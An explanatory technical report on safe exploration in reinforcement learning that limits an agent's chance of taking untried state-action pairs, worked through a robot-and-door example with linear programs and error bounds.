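# Safe exploration by limiting the chance of unknown transitions

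## What is an unknown transition, and why would a learner avoid it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or the learner, improves at a task by acting and receiving numerical rewards. The agent does not know beforehand what its actions will lead to, so it has to try them, which researchers call exploration. Some actions do damage that no later action can repair, and research on safe exploration aims to let an agent learn without such damage. One safeguard is to record which actions the agent has tried often enough to predict their outcomes, and to keep the chance that it takes any other action below a chosen threshold.

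### States, actions and episodes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop between an agent and its surroundings, called the environment. The environment gives the agent a state (a description of the current situation), the agent selects an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. An episode is one run of this loop from the first state to the last. Some episodes end naturally, as when a robot reaches its goal or falls over. In other tasks, the designer fixes the number of steps, called the horizon, H.

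The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. For any given s and a, these probabilities add up to 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. If a robot moves differently when its battery is low, the state has to include the battery level or the assumption fails. Much of the theory also assumes that the agent can observe exactly which state it is in, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents as a simplification. Real machines often observe only part of the state.

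A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case one action for each state. Since transitions are random, the same policy can earn different total rewards in different episodes, so its value is the average, or expected, sum of the rewards r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H over an episode. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures performance this way. Other work gives later rewards less weight or divides the sum by the number of steps, but the basic idea is the same.

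A state-action pair is one action taken in one state, and its transition is the random move to the next state. "Turn left" at the top of a staircase and "turn left" in an open hall are different pairs, so the agent learns nothing about turning left at the staircase just by turning left in the hall.

### A robot and a door

In this example, a robot works shifts of H = 10 steps and starts each shift in corridor A. In the corridor it can stay, which earns a reward of 0.4 per step, or walk, which earns nothing and takes it to workshop B with probability 0.8 and to lobby C with probability 0.2. In the workshop it can only work, which earns 0.7 per step and keeps it there. In the lobby it earns nothing and can either return to the corridor or go through a door it has never tried.

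| Place | Action | Reward | Next place | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor A | stay | 0.4 | A | known |
| Corridor A | walk | 0 | B (probability 0.8) or C (0.2) | known |
| Workshop B | work | 0.7 | B | known |
| Lobby C | back | 0 | A | known |
| Lobby C | door | 0 | a room that pays 1 per step | unknown |

The last row lists facts that the robot does not have. The table does not show that each passage through the door also damages the robot with probability 0.1. This damage does not affect the reward the robot is learning to increase, so the robot would get no sign of it from the reward.

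### What makes a pair known

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can estimate them by counting. In *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) write n(s, a) for the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and n(s, a, s′) for the number of those times it landed in s′. The estimate of T(s′ | s, a) is n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a). If the robot has walked 100 times and reached the workshop 79 times, its estimate is 0.79.

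Such an estimate improves slowly. When the true probability is 0.8, the typical error (one standard deviation) is 0.04 after 100 tries, and reducing it to 0.004 takes 10,000 tries. The designer has to decide when the estimate is good enough, and does so by setting a visit threshold, m. A pair is known once the agent has taken it m times, and unknown until then. The known set, K, contains all pairs known at a given moment. An unknown transition occurs when the agent takes a pair outside K.

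"Known" therefore means well sampled, which is weaker than certain. An outcome with a 1% chance on each try has about a 37% chance of never occurring in 100 tries, so a pair can enter K even if it has a rare, harmful outcome that the agent has never seen. A larger m makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Counting also works only if the agent returns to the same state and recognises it, which is a reasonable assumption for a building with four rooms but much less so for camera images.

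It also matters that the agent counts state-action pairs rather than states. If it treated a state as known only after trying every action there often enough, one untried door would make the whole lobby unknown, and the robot could not walk down the corridor without risking an unknown state. When the agent counts pairs, only going through that door is unknown.

An agent that tries to use only known state-action pairs cannot always do so. Suppose it has taken an action m times in some state, which makes that pair known, but one of those times it landed in a state where it has not tried any action m times. Taking the known action again may return the agent to that state, where every choice is unknown. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) calls a set of pairs closed if, for every pair in it and every next state that has a positive probability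 of following, the set contains at least one action for that next state. An agent that starts in a closed set can therefore always choose its next pair from that set.

The robot's known set is closed because every known action leads to a place where the robot has another known action. Staying leads to the corridor, walking leads to the workshop or the lobby, working leads to the workshop, and going back leads to the corridor. The robot will go through the door only if its policy selects the door. In larger tasks, the known set often has gaps, particularly early on, so a random outcome can take an agent out of it. This is one reason to limit the probability of an unknown transition rather than forbid it.

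### A line drawn in order to cross it

The division into known and unknown comes from work on learning efficiency, not safety. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced the algorithm E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit) to prove that an agent could reach near-optimal reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the task. Earlier results for general MDPs had guaranteed success only in the limit of infinite experience. E3 labels each state as known or unknown. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least there. In a known state, it builds a partial model of the task that replaces all states that aren't known with a single absorbing state, which the agent can enter but never leave.

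The agent then solves this copy twice. In the first calculation, the absorbing state gives no reward, and the result is the best policy that relies on known states alone. In the second, the absorbing state gives the maximum reward and every other state gives zero, which yields a policy for leaving the known region. The agent follows the first policy if it is already close to the best possible, and otherwise follows the second to look for something unknown.

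Kearns and Singh proved that a learner can always either get enough reward within the known states or have a decent chance of leaving them and learning something. Under the best policy for the full task, some paths stay among the known states and the rest leave them. If the best expected return within the known states falls short of the best overall by more than some amount α, the paths that leave must contribute at least α. No path can return more than a maximum G, so the probability of leaving must be at least α/G. For example, if G is 10 and the known states fall short by 1, the best policy leaves them at least one time in ten.

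*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gets the same result with a simpler algorithm, which labels each state-action pair "known" or "unknown". The agent plans as if every unknown pair gave the maximum reward and led to a fictitious state that keeps giving it forever, then follows the best plan. If that plan includes an unknown pair, the agent gathers data there, and after enough visits it replaces these assumptions with its own observations. If the plan avoids unknown pairs despite their assumed rewards, the known ones must be nearly as good as anything available. Assuming the best about unknown pairs is called optimism in the face of uncertainty.

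An R-max robot standing in lobby C would take the door on every visit until it had passed through m times. The proofs require a very large m. For a task with four states, a planning horizon of ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and an error allowance of 0.1, Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula gives more than four billion visits per state-action pair. Kearns and Singh say their own bounds are far too large to show practical relevance, and a designer would choose a much smaller m. The algorithm would still need repeated visits to exactly those pairs whose consequences nobody has checked.

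### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Repeated visits are harmless if the agent can always recover. Brafman and Tennenholtz say their results are primarily interesting in tasks where every state is reachable from every other, a property called ergodicity in the MDP literature. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) explain informally that any mistake in an ergodic environment can eventually be forgiven. They object that authors present the assumption as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A crashed robot helicopter cannot recover on its own, and a skier who enters a valley with no lift cannot get back up. They argue that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place.

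A trap is a state or set of states from which the agent can never regain its former prospects. The guarantees for E3 and R-max still hold when traps exist, but they do not ensure that the agent avoids them. For tasks that are not ergodic, Kearns and Singh suggest asking only that the agent end up with a policy that is near-optimal for the state it is then in. Strehl and Littman's later definition of efficient learning, written with Li, likewise compares the agent at each step with the best possible from its current state. An agent that has crashed its helicopter meets this standard, because every policy is optimal from that state. Strehl and colleagues also state that they do not limit how badly the agent may act on the steps where it falls short.

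The difficulty extends beyond these two algorithms. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves, under stated assumptions, that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in the long run must keep trying everything until every conceivable event, including its own destruction, has either happened or become impossible to bring about.

### The same line in reverse

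The safeguard tracks what is known in the same way as E3 and R-max, but reverses their objective. When the E3 agent explores, it looks for a policy with a high chance of leaving the known region. The safeguard computes the corresponding chance for pairs, called the exit probability, which is the chance that a policy takes at least one unknown pair within an episode. It requires this probability to stay below an exit limit, κ. The agent can maximize its reward within that limit.

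This requires visit counts and estimated transitions, but no description of what counts as harm. Most methods for safe exploration do need one. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a function that scores the safety of each state, and admits a new state only when a worst-case estimate from similar states puts its score above a threshold. Roderick and colleagues mark dangerous state-action pairs with negative rewards, which their agent knows from the start. The agent must still discover which harmless-looking actions lead to danger later, as when a tightrope walker loses balance a moment before falling. Bossens and Bishop (2022), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)*, extend E3 with a separate cost for each action and keep the expected total cost within a budget. These methods are sensible when someone can specify the harm in advance,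 but the robot's designers have never seen the room behind the door and could not have listed the damage.

Limiting unknown transitions requires no description of harm, but it also holds the agent back from unknown states that are harmless. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) divides states into known and unknown, and separately into error states and the rest, so a state can be unknown without being an error state. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) reports a similar effect in a method that starts by assuming that all unvisited states are likely to lead to danger. The resulting policy tends to confine the agent to the region it already considers safe. The paper treats this as a defect and corrects it by sending the agent outside that region.

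The opposite error is also possible. A pair that the agent has taken m times counts as known even if it does harm every time, so the limit doesn't restrict it. If the damage had come from the workshop instead of the door, the limit would have let the robot keep working there.

In the example, the harm and the room with the highest reward are both on the unknown side. A robot that learned from reward alone would discover the reward of 1 per step but never the damage, and the more often it went through the door, the more highly it would value doing so.

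## How can the chance of an unknown transition be computed and limited?

The exit probability is the chance that the agent takes at least one unknown pair in an episode. To keep it below its limit, the agent has to compute it before the episode starts. The agent can do this without predicting what happens after an unknown pair, because the exit probability depends only on events up to the first one.

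### A copy of the task that ends at the first exit

Suppose the agent takes its first unknown pair at step t. Every pair it took before that was known, so the probability of this particular course of events is

π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × T(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) × π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The transition of the unknown pair (sₜ, aₜ) does not appear in the product. The exit probability is the sum of such products over all courses of events that end in a first exit, so the agent can calculate it from its own policy and the data it already holds.

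The sum is easier to organise with the known-set MDP, a copy of the task like E3's in which every unknown pair leads to an absorbing end state. Any policy has the same exit probability in the copy as in the real task. *A Hybrid PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2020) gives each unknown pair its own end state and calls taking such a pair an escape event. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a similar copy, but counts a state as known at a given step only after m tries of every action there. Its proof also relies on the copy and the true task being identical until the agent reaches a place where it lacks data.

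The calculation runs backwards from the end of the episode. Let eₕ(s) be the chance of an exit from step h onward when the agent is in state s and has not yet exited. This chance is zero after the last step. At any earlier step, eₕ(s) is the average, under the policy, of a value assigned to each action. The value is 1 for an unknown action and the average of eₕ₊₁ over the possible next states for a known action.

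Suppose the robot walks at step 1. If it lands in lobby C, it opens the door with probability 0.25 and otherwise goes back, and it never opens the door on later visits. Then e₂(C) is 0.25 and e₂(B) is 0, so the exit probability is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the robot instead kept walking whenever it returned to the corridor, and opened the door with probability 0.25 on every visit to the lobby, the exit probability would be about 0.059. An exit limit of κ = 0.05 allows the first policy but not the second.

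The limit can also restrict known actions. If the robot had not yet gone back from the lobby m times, it would have no known action there, and walking would by itself give an exit probability of 0.2. With κ = 0.05, the robot could walk during at most a quarter of its shifts.

If the agent takes the smallest contribution at each state instead of the average, the same calculation gives the lowest exit probability that any policy can achieve. If this probability is above κ, no policy meets the limit. This is always the case at the start, when nothing is known and the first action is certain to be an exit. The designer must therefore supply some known pairs, for instance from earlier operation under human control. Roderick and colleagues also give their agent an initial set of safe pairs, and argue that without such knowledge no method can guarantee that the first step is safe.

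### Counting exits over a whole episode

The limit applies to the whole episode rather than to each step. A 5% chance of an exit at every step would mean about a 40% chance of at least one exit over ten steps. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) study the closely related problem of keeping a system within a set of safe states with at least a required probability. They argue that for tasks of fixed length, a guarantee for the whole run is generally more meaningful than one for each step.

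A cautious designer could divide the limit by the number of steps and allow a 0.5% chance at each. The total could then never exceed 5%, but the robot would leave most of that 5% unused, since it has little use for the door late in a shift. Schmid and colleagues avoid this kind of approximation by adding one binary variable to the state, which is 1 until the system first leaves the safe set and 0 from then on. The absorbing end state serves the same purpose in the known-set MDP.

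The agent can also compute the exit probability as an expected sum. Each episode in the copy contains either no exit or one exit, so the expected number of exits equals the exit probability. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) prove the corresponding result for the risk of entering an error state in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They count 1 when an episode ends in such a state, and show that the expected total equals the risk. Rewards in reinforcement learning are often discounted over time, but this count must not be. With a discount of 0.9 per step, an exit at step ten would count as only 0.39 of an exit.

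In the real task, the expected number of unknown transitions differs from the exit probability. A robot that goes through the door at step 2 spends the remaining eight steps in a room where it knows nothing, which makes nine unknown transitions. If this happens in 5% of shifts, the expected number per shift is 0.45, nine times the exit probability. The expected number is still an upper bound on the exit probability, because the chance that something happens at least once is never greater than the average number of times it happens. This is a case of Markov's inequality, which *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses to bound the probability that an agent has to fall back on a safe policy. Budgets for expected cost, such as the one in E4, limit the chance of an exit only through this looser bound.

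### The planning problem as a linear program

The agent must find the policy with the highest reward among those that respect the limit, which it can do without checking policies one by one. Let xₕ(s, a) be the probability that the agent reaches step h without an earlier exit, is then in state s, and takes action a. These probabilities form an occupancy measure. Each one is also the expected number of visits to (s, a) at step h.

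The numbers have to describe a possible course of an episode. At step 1, the values for each state must add up to the probability of starting there. After that, whatever arrives in a state must have come from known pairs:

Σₐ xₕ₊₁(s′, a) = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ in K xₕ(s, a) T(s′ | s, a).

Probability that goes to an unknown pair leaves the calculation, because the copy ends there. The exit limit is one more line:

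Σₕ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ not in K xₕ(s, a) ≤ κ.

The agent maximises the expected reward from known pairs plus whatever value the designer assigns to an exit, subject to these conditions and with no xₕ(s, a) below zero. The objective and every condition are sums of the xₕ(s, a) values multiplied by constants, so this is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve quickly. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, it has 200 variables. The resulting policy chooses action a in state s at step h with probability xₕ(s, a) divided by the sum of xₕ(s, a′) over all actions a′. In the robot's plan, x₂(C, back) is 0.15 and x₂(C, door) is 0.05, so if the robot reaches the lobby at step 2, it opens the door with probability 0.05/0.20, or one quarter.

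*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) solves a program of the same kind for tasks that never end, where the variables are long-run shares of time. The agent knows the transitions but has to learn the rewards and costs. In the first episode, there may be no policy that satisfies the constraints under the agent's cautious estimates, so in practice the agent keeps running a safe baseline policy until there is one.

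### Why the best plan may involve a coin

The robot's plan is random. Without the limit it wouldn't need to be, because some optimal policy would pick a single action in each state at each step. With the limit, some optimal policy chooses randomly in at most one state at one step. This is because a linear program with an optimal solution has one with no more positive variables than constraints. Here there is one constraint for each state and step the agent can reach, plus one for the limit. Each reachable state and step needs at least one positive variable for the action taken there, which leaves at most one for a second action.

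The same result has a geometric explanation. Each deterministic policy is a point on a graph of planned reward against exit probability. If the agent picks one of several policies at random before the episode and follows it throughout, the resulting exit probability and planned reward are weighted averages of those policies' values, so the attainable points fill a polygon. The highest reward within the limit lies on the polygon's upper edge, and any point on an edge is a mixture of the two corners at its ends, so two deterministic policies are enough to reach it. Schmid and colleagues conclude that two are enough for every attainable point, but in a task with finitely many policies, a point inside the polygon can need three. The agent has no reason to choose such a point.

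For the robot, the two corners are a policy that never opens the door, which has an exit probability of 0, and one that always opens it, which has an exit probability of 0.2. If the robot follows the second policy in a quarter of its shifts and the first in the rest, its overall exit probability is 0.05. Tossing the coin in the lobby gives the same exit probability and expected reward.

Other methods penalize each exit and adjust the penalty to approach the limit. Schmid and colleagues repeatedly halve the range of possible penalties until they have two policies, one on each side of the required safety level, and then mix them. Geibel and Wysotzki gradually give reward more weight relative to risk until the risk passes the threshold. Their method looks for a single deterministic policy, which in the robot's case would leave the allowed chance unused. If the penalty is above a certain level,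 the robot keeps the door shut on every visit, and if it is lower, the robot opens the door on every first arrival, so no penalty gives a chance of 0.05.

The limit therefore holds on average over the random draw. In one shift in four, the robot follows a policy with an exit probability of 0.2, four times the limit, and this can be known before the shift begins. Schmid and colleagues call such behaviour controversial for many applications, and warn that when all safe choices have serious drawbacks, an optimal policy may recommend choices that are likely to violate safety. A designer who finds this unacceptable can require a deterministic plan. For example, the robot could open the door only on its second arrival at the lobby, an arrival that occurs in 4% of shifts if it keeps walking.

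### How much an exit is worth to the planner

The linear program needs a value for leaving the known set, but the agent has no data to estimate it. The value chosen determines whether the agent explores at all.

Suppose the designer sets the value to zero. When the robot reaches the lobby at step 2, it has nine steps left. Going back to the corridor and taking the best known actions earns about 4.55 on average, while opening the door is worth zero, so the robot never opens it. If the known set is closed, as the robot's is, the agent can stay in it indefinitely and never add a pair to it.

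Suppose instead that the designer assumes the maximum reward of 1 for every remaining step, as R-max does. The door is then worth 9, compared with 4.55, and the robot opens it as often as the limit allows. It keeps doing this in every episode until it has taken the door m times, unless it finds a better use for the allowance. The planned reward is based on an assumption, but it cannot be far above the real one. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) shows that the overestimate is at most the exit probability when total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

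Later exploration algorithms, such as the one in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018), make the same assumption without the limit. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* describes ZeroRMax, a variant of R-max that also sets the reward of every known state to zero, as E3 does when it looks for a route out of the known states. Adding the limit to such an algorithm changes how often the agent leaves the known states, but not how much it values leaving. The agent is still optimistic about unknown states but is cautious about how often it enters them. Zheng and Ratliff follow a similar principle, which they summarise as optimism about uncertain rewards and pessimism about uncertain costs.

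### Allowing for errors in the estimates

The calculation so far has treated the transition probabilities of known pairs as exact, but the agent has only estimates. Suppose the robot estimates its chance of reaching the lobby as 0.19 when it is actually 0.20. To use its whole limit of 0.05, it plans to open the door on 0.05/0.19, or 26.3%, of first arrivals. The true exit probability is then 0.20 × 0.263 = 0.0526, which is above the limit.

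A general correction uses the L1 distance between the true and estimated probability distributions, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. In the robot's case it is |0.81 − 0.80| + |0.19 − 0.20| = 0.02. Suppose this distance is at most τ for every known pair. Now suppose two agents follow the same policy, one in the true task and one in the estimated copy. As long as they are in the same state and take the same action, one can arrange their random moves so that they land in different states with probability at most τ/2 at each step. Over H steps, the chance that they ever separate is at most Hτ/2. If they never separate, either both exit or neither does, so the true and estimated exit probabilities differ by at most Hτ/2. An agent that plans with the reduced limit κ − Hτ/2 will therefore meet the true limit κ.

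This correction grows with the number of steps and can exceed 1, making it useless as a bound on a probability. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) avoids this problem by measuring how much the two distributions overlap. With this approach, the chance that the two agents have not diverged after H steps is at least (1 − τ/2)ᴴ, so the error is at most 1 − (1 − τ/2)ᴴ. For τ = 0.2 and ten steps, this bound is 0.65, while the simpler formula gives 1. When τ is small enough for a strict limit, the two formulas give nearly the same result.

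The chance of an exit is easier to predict than total reward. In *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) allow for an error in total reward that grows with the square of the number of steps, because a wrongly predicted transition early in an episode can affect the predicted reward at every later step. An exit counts only once, so the error in its predicted chance grows in proportion to the number of steps.

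To achieve a given τ, the agent needs enough visits to each pair. He and Parker use an inequality due to Weissman, which bounds the chance that an estimated distribution is far from the true one. Applying it to all S × A pairs at once, with a total failure probability of δ, gives

m ≥ (2/τ²) ln((2ˢ − 2)SA/δ),

where the exponent is the number of states, S. Take a task with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, a failure probability of 0.05, and an allowed error of 0.01 in the exit probability. Then Hτ/2 = 0.01 requires τ = 0.002, so 2/τ² is 500,000. The logarithm is ln(1,022 × 20/0.05), or about 12.92. The result is about 6.5 million visits per pair.

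| Visits per pair | Guaranteed τ | Guaranteed error in the exit probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.51 | none (the formula gives 2.5) |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0051 | 0.025 |
| 6,460,000 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

At one action per second, a physical robot would need about 75 days for each pair and four years for all 20. If the agent may take an unknown pair only once in 20 episodes, 6.5 million visits would require about 129 million episodes.

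The actual error is usually much smaller than the formula allows for. The formula covers a task in which every estimate is wrong by the maximum amount, every error makes an exit seem less likely, and a single misjudged step turns a certain stay into a certain exit. In the robot's plan, only the estimate for walking matters, and the exit probability is off by only a quarter of that estimate's error. After 10,000 walks, the estimate is typically off by 0.004, which changes the exit probability by 0.001. But even for a single pair with two possible outcomes, the general method would require millions of visits, because most of that number comes from 2/τ² and not from the number of states.

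With the lower m that designers would choose in practice, the limit holds only approximately. That is reasonable when κ is a rough judgement, but searching for a policy biases the remaining error. An agent that searches for the best policy within the limit will tend to pick one whose exit probability it underestimates from its data, as the robot does when it underestimates its chance of reaching the lobby. The typical error of a single estimate is no longer valid after such a search, but the bound of Hτ/2 still is, because it covers every policy at once.

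A worst-case calculation for the particular policy can also replace the flat deduction. He and Parker's learner keeps a set of all transition probabilities that are consistent with its data, and looks for plans that reach rarely visited pairs even under the least favourable member of the set. An agent with an exit limit could use the same type of set for the opposite purpose, by requiring the exit probability to stay below κ under every member. Uncertainty about the workshop, from which the robot never exits, would then place no extra restriction on the robot.

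### Learning the chance of danger without a model

The linear program requires a list of all states and an estimate of every known transition. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* presents a method that needs no transition model but does need a signal that marks unsafe states. The method treats unvisited states as unsafe, so limiting the chance of entering an unsafe state also limits the chance of entering an unvisited one.

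The agent estimates the probability that each action will eventually lead to an unsafe state. In the simplest version, these estimates start between 0.99 and 1. As the agent gathers experience, they fall where it finds it can operate safely. Its safe set consists of the states from which its current policy has a probability of at most α of reaching an unsafe state.

To change its policy without exceeding α, the agent uses a Lyapunov function, which here is an upper estimate of the danger ahead that must not increase, on average, from one step to the next. The agent starts with the estimated danger under its current policy and adds a small allowance for each step it expects to remain in the episode. If α is 0.2, a state's current danger is 0.1, and the agent expects ten more steps from there, that state allows 0.01 per step. The agent uses the smallest such allowance over all states in the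 safe set. A new policy is acceptable if, in each state, the danger incurred now plus the function's average value at the next state is no greater than the function's value at the current state. Applying this condition repeatedly shows that the total danger from any state in the safe set stays at or below α.

The agent selects the safest acceptable policy and uses it to determine the new safe set. If the estimates are exact, the safe set never shrinks. The condition is stricter than the limit itself, so it can exclude policies that are safe enough, but it allows the agent to check each state separately.

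The agent explores beyond the safe set with a separate policy, the most dangerous one that still meets the condition. This policy tends to head for unvisited states because they count as dangerous. In the paper's example, the agent has visited the first three squares in a row of five. From the third square, it moves to the fourth with probability α and otherwise turns back. If it repeatedly reaches the fourth square and returns safely, its estimate of the danger there falls and the square joins the safe set. The chance of leaving the safe set stays at α only if the agent makes this choice once per episode, for the same reason that the robot may toss its coin only on its first arrival at the lobby.

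The experiments set α to 0.2, so up to one episode in five could end in an unsafe state. In one simulated task, the agent had to bring a moving point to rest near the centre of a line while random disturbances altered its acceleration. After 100 million steps, the agent with the exploratory policy recognised 44% of the safe states, averaged over 20 runs, compared with 34% for an ordinary learner. The advantage appeared mainly early on, because the edge of the safe set became harder to reach as the set grew. All agents stayed within the safety limit, though a cap on episode length also reduced their chances of reaching an unsafe state.

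The second task used a simulated robot arm with two joints, and neural networks in place of tables. Over ten runs, the agent with the exploratory policy wrongly classed 4.10% of all states as safe, compared with 7.30% for the ordinary learner and 5.22% for the version without the exploratory policy. Its best run recognised 77.7% of the safe states. The results varied widely, and in some runs the exploratory policy behaved much like the safe one. The paper suggests running the method several times and keeping the best result. This is easy in simulation, but on a physical machine each additional run would risk damage.

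The guarantee is also weaker in practice because the agent has to judge danger from its own estimates. In the arm experiment, the agent therefore returned to the safe policy, as an added safeguard, whenever fewer than 80% of its last 100 episodes had ended safely. This check responds only after unsafe episodes have occurred, whereas the agent can estimate the exit probability before it moves.

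## How much reward does the limit cost?

An exit limit does not reduce reward if the best policy never takes an unknown pair, or does so rarely enough to stay within κ. Otherwise the agent loses some of the reward available outside the known set. The loss depends mainly on how often the best policy would leave the known set, and a short argument about the known-set MDP gives an upper bound on the loss.

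### The reward that the copy leaves out

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the end state of the known-set MDP pays nothing. Let V(π) be a policy's expected total reward over H steps in the real task, V_K(π) its expected total in the copy, and p(π) its exit probability. Then

V_K(π) ≤ V(π) ≤ V_K(π) + H × p(π).

For the proof, suppose the policy runs in both tasks with the same random outcomes until it takes an unknown pair. In an episode without an exit, the two total rewards are identical. If the exit comes at step t, the totals agree up to step t − 1. From then on the copy gives no reward, while the real task gives between 0 and 1 on each of the H − t + 1 remaining steps. The real total is therefore between 0 and H higher than the copy's. Since only a fraction p(π) of episodes contain an exit, the average difference is at most H × p(π).

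For example, a robot that walks at step 1 and always opens the door earns 6.64 per shift in the real building. In the copy it earns 5.04, all of it from the workshop. The difference is 1.6, which is within the inequality's bound of 2.

The left-hand inequality, which Kearns and Singh prove for known states, requires rewards that are never negative. If the room behind the door took reward away, leaving it out of the copy would overstate the policy's value. Kearns and Singh avoid this by adding a constant to every reward. In episodes of fixed length, this doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes zero the lowest possible reward. An exit leads to an end state with zero reward, so in the copy it is now the worst outcome for the agent's reward.

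### Explore or exploit

The optimal policy π* has value V* and exit probability p*. If p* is below ε/H, the right-hand inequality implies that V_K(π*) is greater than V* − ε, so the reward that π* collects before any exit is already within ε of the optimum.

If the known set is closed, the agent can collect that reward without leaving the set. It follows π* until π* would take an unknown pair, then takes only known actions. It earns the same as π* up to that point and at least zero afterwards. So either some policy confined to known pairs is within ε of optimal, or the optimal policy exits the known set with probability at least ε/H.

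This is the explore-or-exploit lemma that Kearns and Singh proved for E3, with H as the maximum return and pairs in place of states. Bossens and Bishop prove the same either-or result for policies that stay within a cost budget.

The agent can use the lemma without knowing p*, because it can calculate from its estimates the highest exit probability that any policy can reach, and p* cannot be larger than that. For the robot this maximum is 0.2, so whatever is behind the door can add at most 2 to a shift's reward. Planning as R-max does gives a tighter bound. If the robot assumes a reward of 1 on every step after an exit, its best plan has a predicted reward of 6.84, compared with 5.95 for the best plan without the door. The robot can therefore work out, before anyone has opened the door, that the door adds at most 0.89 per shift. If the designer considers 0.89 too small to matter, exploration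 can stop.

Strehl and colleagues prove a version for the policy the agent is actually following. Their agent plans optimistically, so it may overestimate the reward it will get. Apart from small errors in the estimates, this happens only if the agent takes an unknown pair or revises its value estimates within the planning horizon. Such an event can reduce the reward by at most twice the largest possible value, V_max. If its probability is below ε/(2V_max), the agent is already within 4ε of optimal. Otherwise, the agent has at least that chance of learning something new. Because there is a limit to how many new things the agent can learn, Strehl and colleagues can limit the number of steps on which it acts poorly.

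### Goals that either succeed or fail

The factor H appears because rewards add up over an episode. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) shows that it disappears when the agent has a goal that it either achieves or doesn't. The paper states goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what should happen over time. In one example, a robot on a 10 × 10 grid has to keep visiting three places in order, forever, without entering unsafe cells. The state of the task includes the robot's progress toward its goal, and a policy's value is the probability that it meets the goal.

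Fu and Topcu also merge all unknown states into one absorbing state, but they count reaching it as success. Every policy then looks at least as good in the copy as it really is. Let f be the policy with the highest chance of success in the copy within T steps. Their lemma gives two possibilities. Either the real success probability of f within T steps is within α of the best possible, or f has a probability of at least α of visiting an unknown state in those T steps. (The unknown state in question is one from which success is not already assured.)

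The proof compares the copy with the real task. In the copy, f does at least as well as the best policy does in the real task. So if f falls short of the best policy by more than α in the real task, the copy must overstate f's reward by more than α. The copy can overstate reward only on paths that enter an unknown state.

The threshold is α rather than α/H because a success probability can't exceed 1, whereas a total reward can reach H. A more useful difference from Kearns and Singh's lemma is that the agent has already computed the policy f, so it can follow f without deciding whether to explore or exploit.

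This lemma does not protect the agent while it is learning. The merged state contains every unknown state, including any that the goal forbids, and the agent plans as though reaching the merged state were a success. The instruction to avoid unsafe cells therefore affects the agent's final policy, but not how it behaves while learning.

Fu and Topcu's experiments, which had no exit limit, also give an idea of how long learning takes. In a task with eight states, their algorithm took 55,321 steps to make every state known with an error allowance of 0.05, and 274,968 steps, about five times as many, with an allowance of 0.01. In the longer run, the agent had found the optimal policy by step 204,468 and spent the remaining 70,500 steps confirming it. The shorter run ended with a slightly worse policy, which succeeded from one of the states with probability 0.22 instead of 0.22445.

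### A bound on the loss

The value inequality also bounds how much reward the agent loses because of the exit limit. The bound below is derived in this report and is not a published theorem. It assumes that the known set is closed and that the agent can choose randomly between two policies before an episode.

Let V_in be the value of the best policy that never leaves the known set. By the argument above, V_in is at least V_K(π*), so V* − V_in is at most H × p*. If p* is no greater than κ, the agent can follow the optimal policy and the limit costs nothing. If p* is greater, let the agent follow π* in a fraction κ/p* of episodes and the best inside policy in the rest. Its exit probability is then exactly κ. It loses V* − V_in in a fraction 1 − κ/p* of episodes, which comes to at most

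(1 − κ/p*) × H × p* = H × (p* − κ).

In both cases, the best policy within the limit loses at most H × max(0, p* − κ) per episode. When the value is a success probability, as in Fu and Topcu's tasks, the loss is at most max(0, p* − κ).

No smaller bound holds for all tasks. Suppose an episode starts in front of an untried door with probability p* and in an empty room otherwise. Known actions give no reward, while the door and everything after it give 1 per step. The optimal policy earns H × p*. A policy that meets a limit κ below p* earns at most H × κ, so it loses at least H × (p* − κ), which equals the bound.

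The derivation shows that a good policy exists within the limit, but the agent may not be able to find it. To mix in the optimal policy, the agent would have to know which unknown pairs are worth taking, and it has no data on any of them. Suppose the lobby has ten untried doors. One leads to the room that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other nine lead to cupboards where the robot earns nothing for the rest of the shift. With κ = 0.05, there is still a policy that earns 6.12. But the doors look alike to the robot, and if it picks one at random it earns 5.76, less than the 5.95 it would earn by leaving them all shut.

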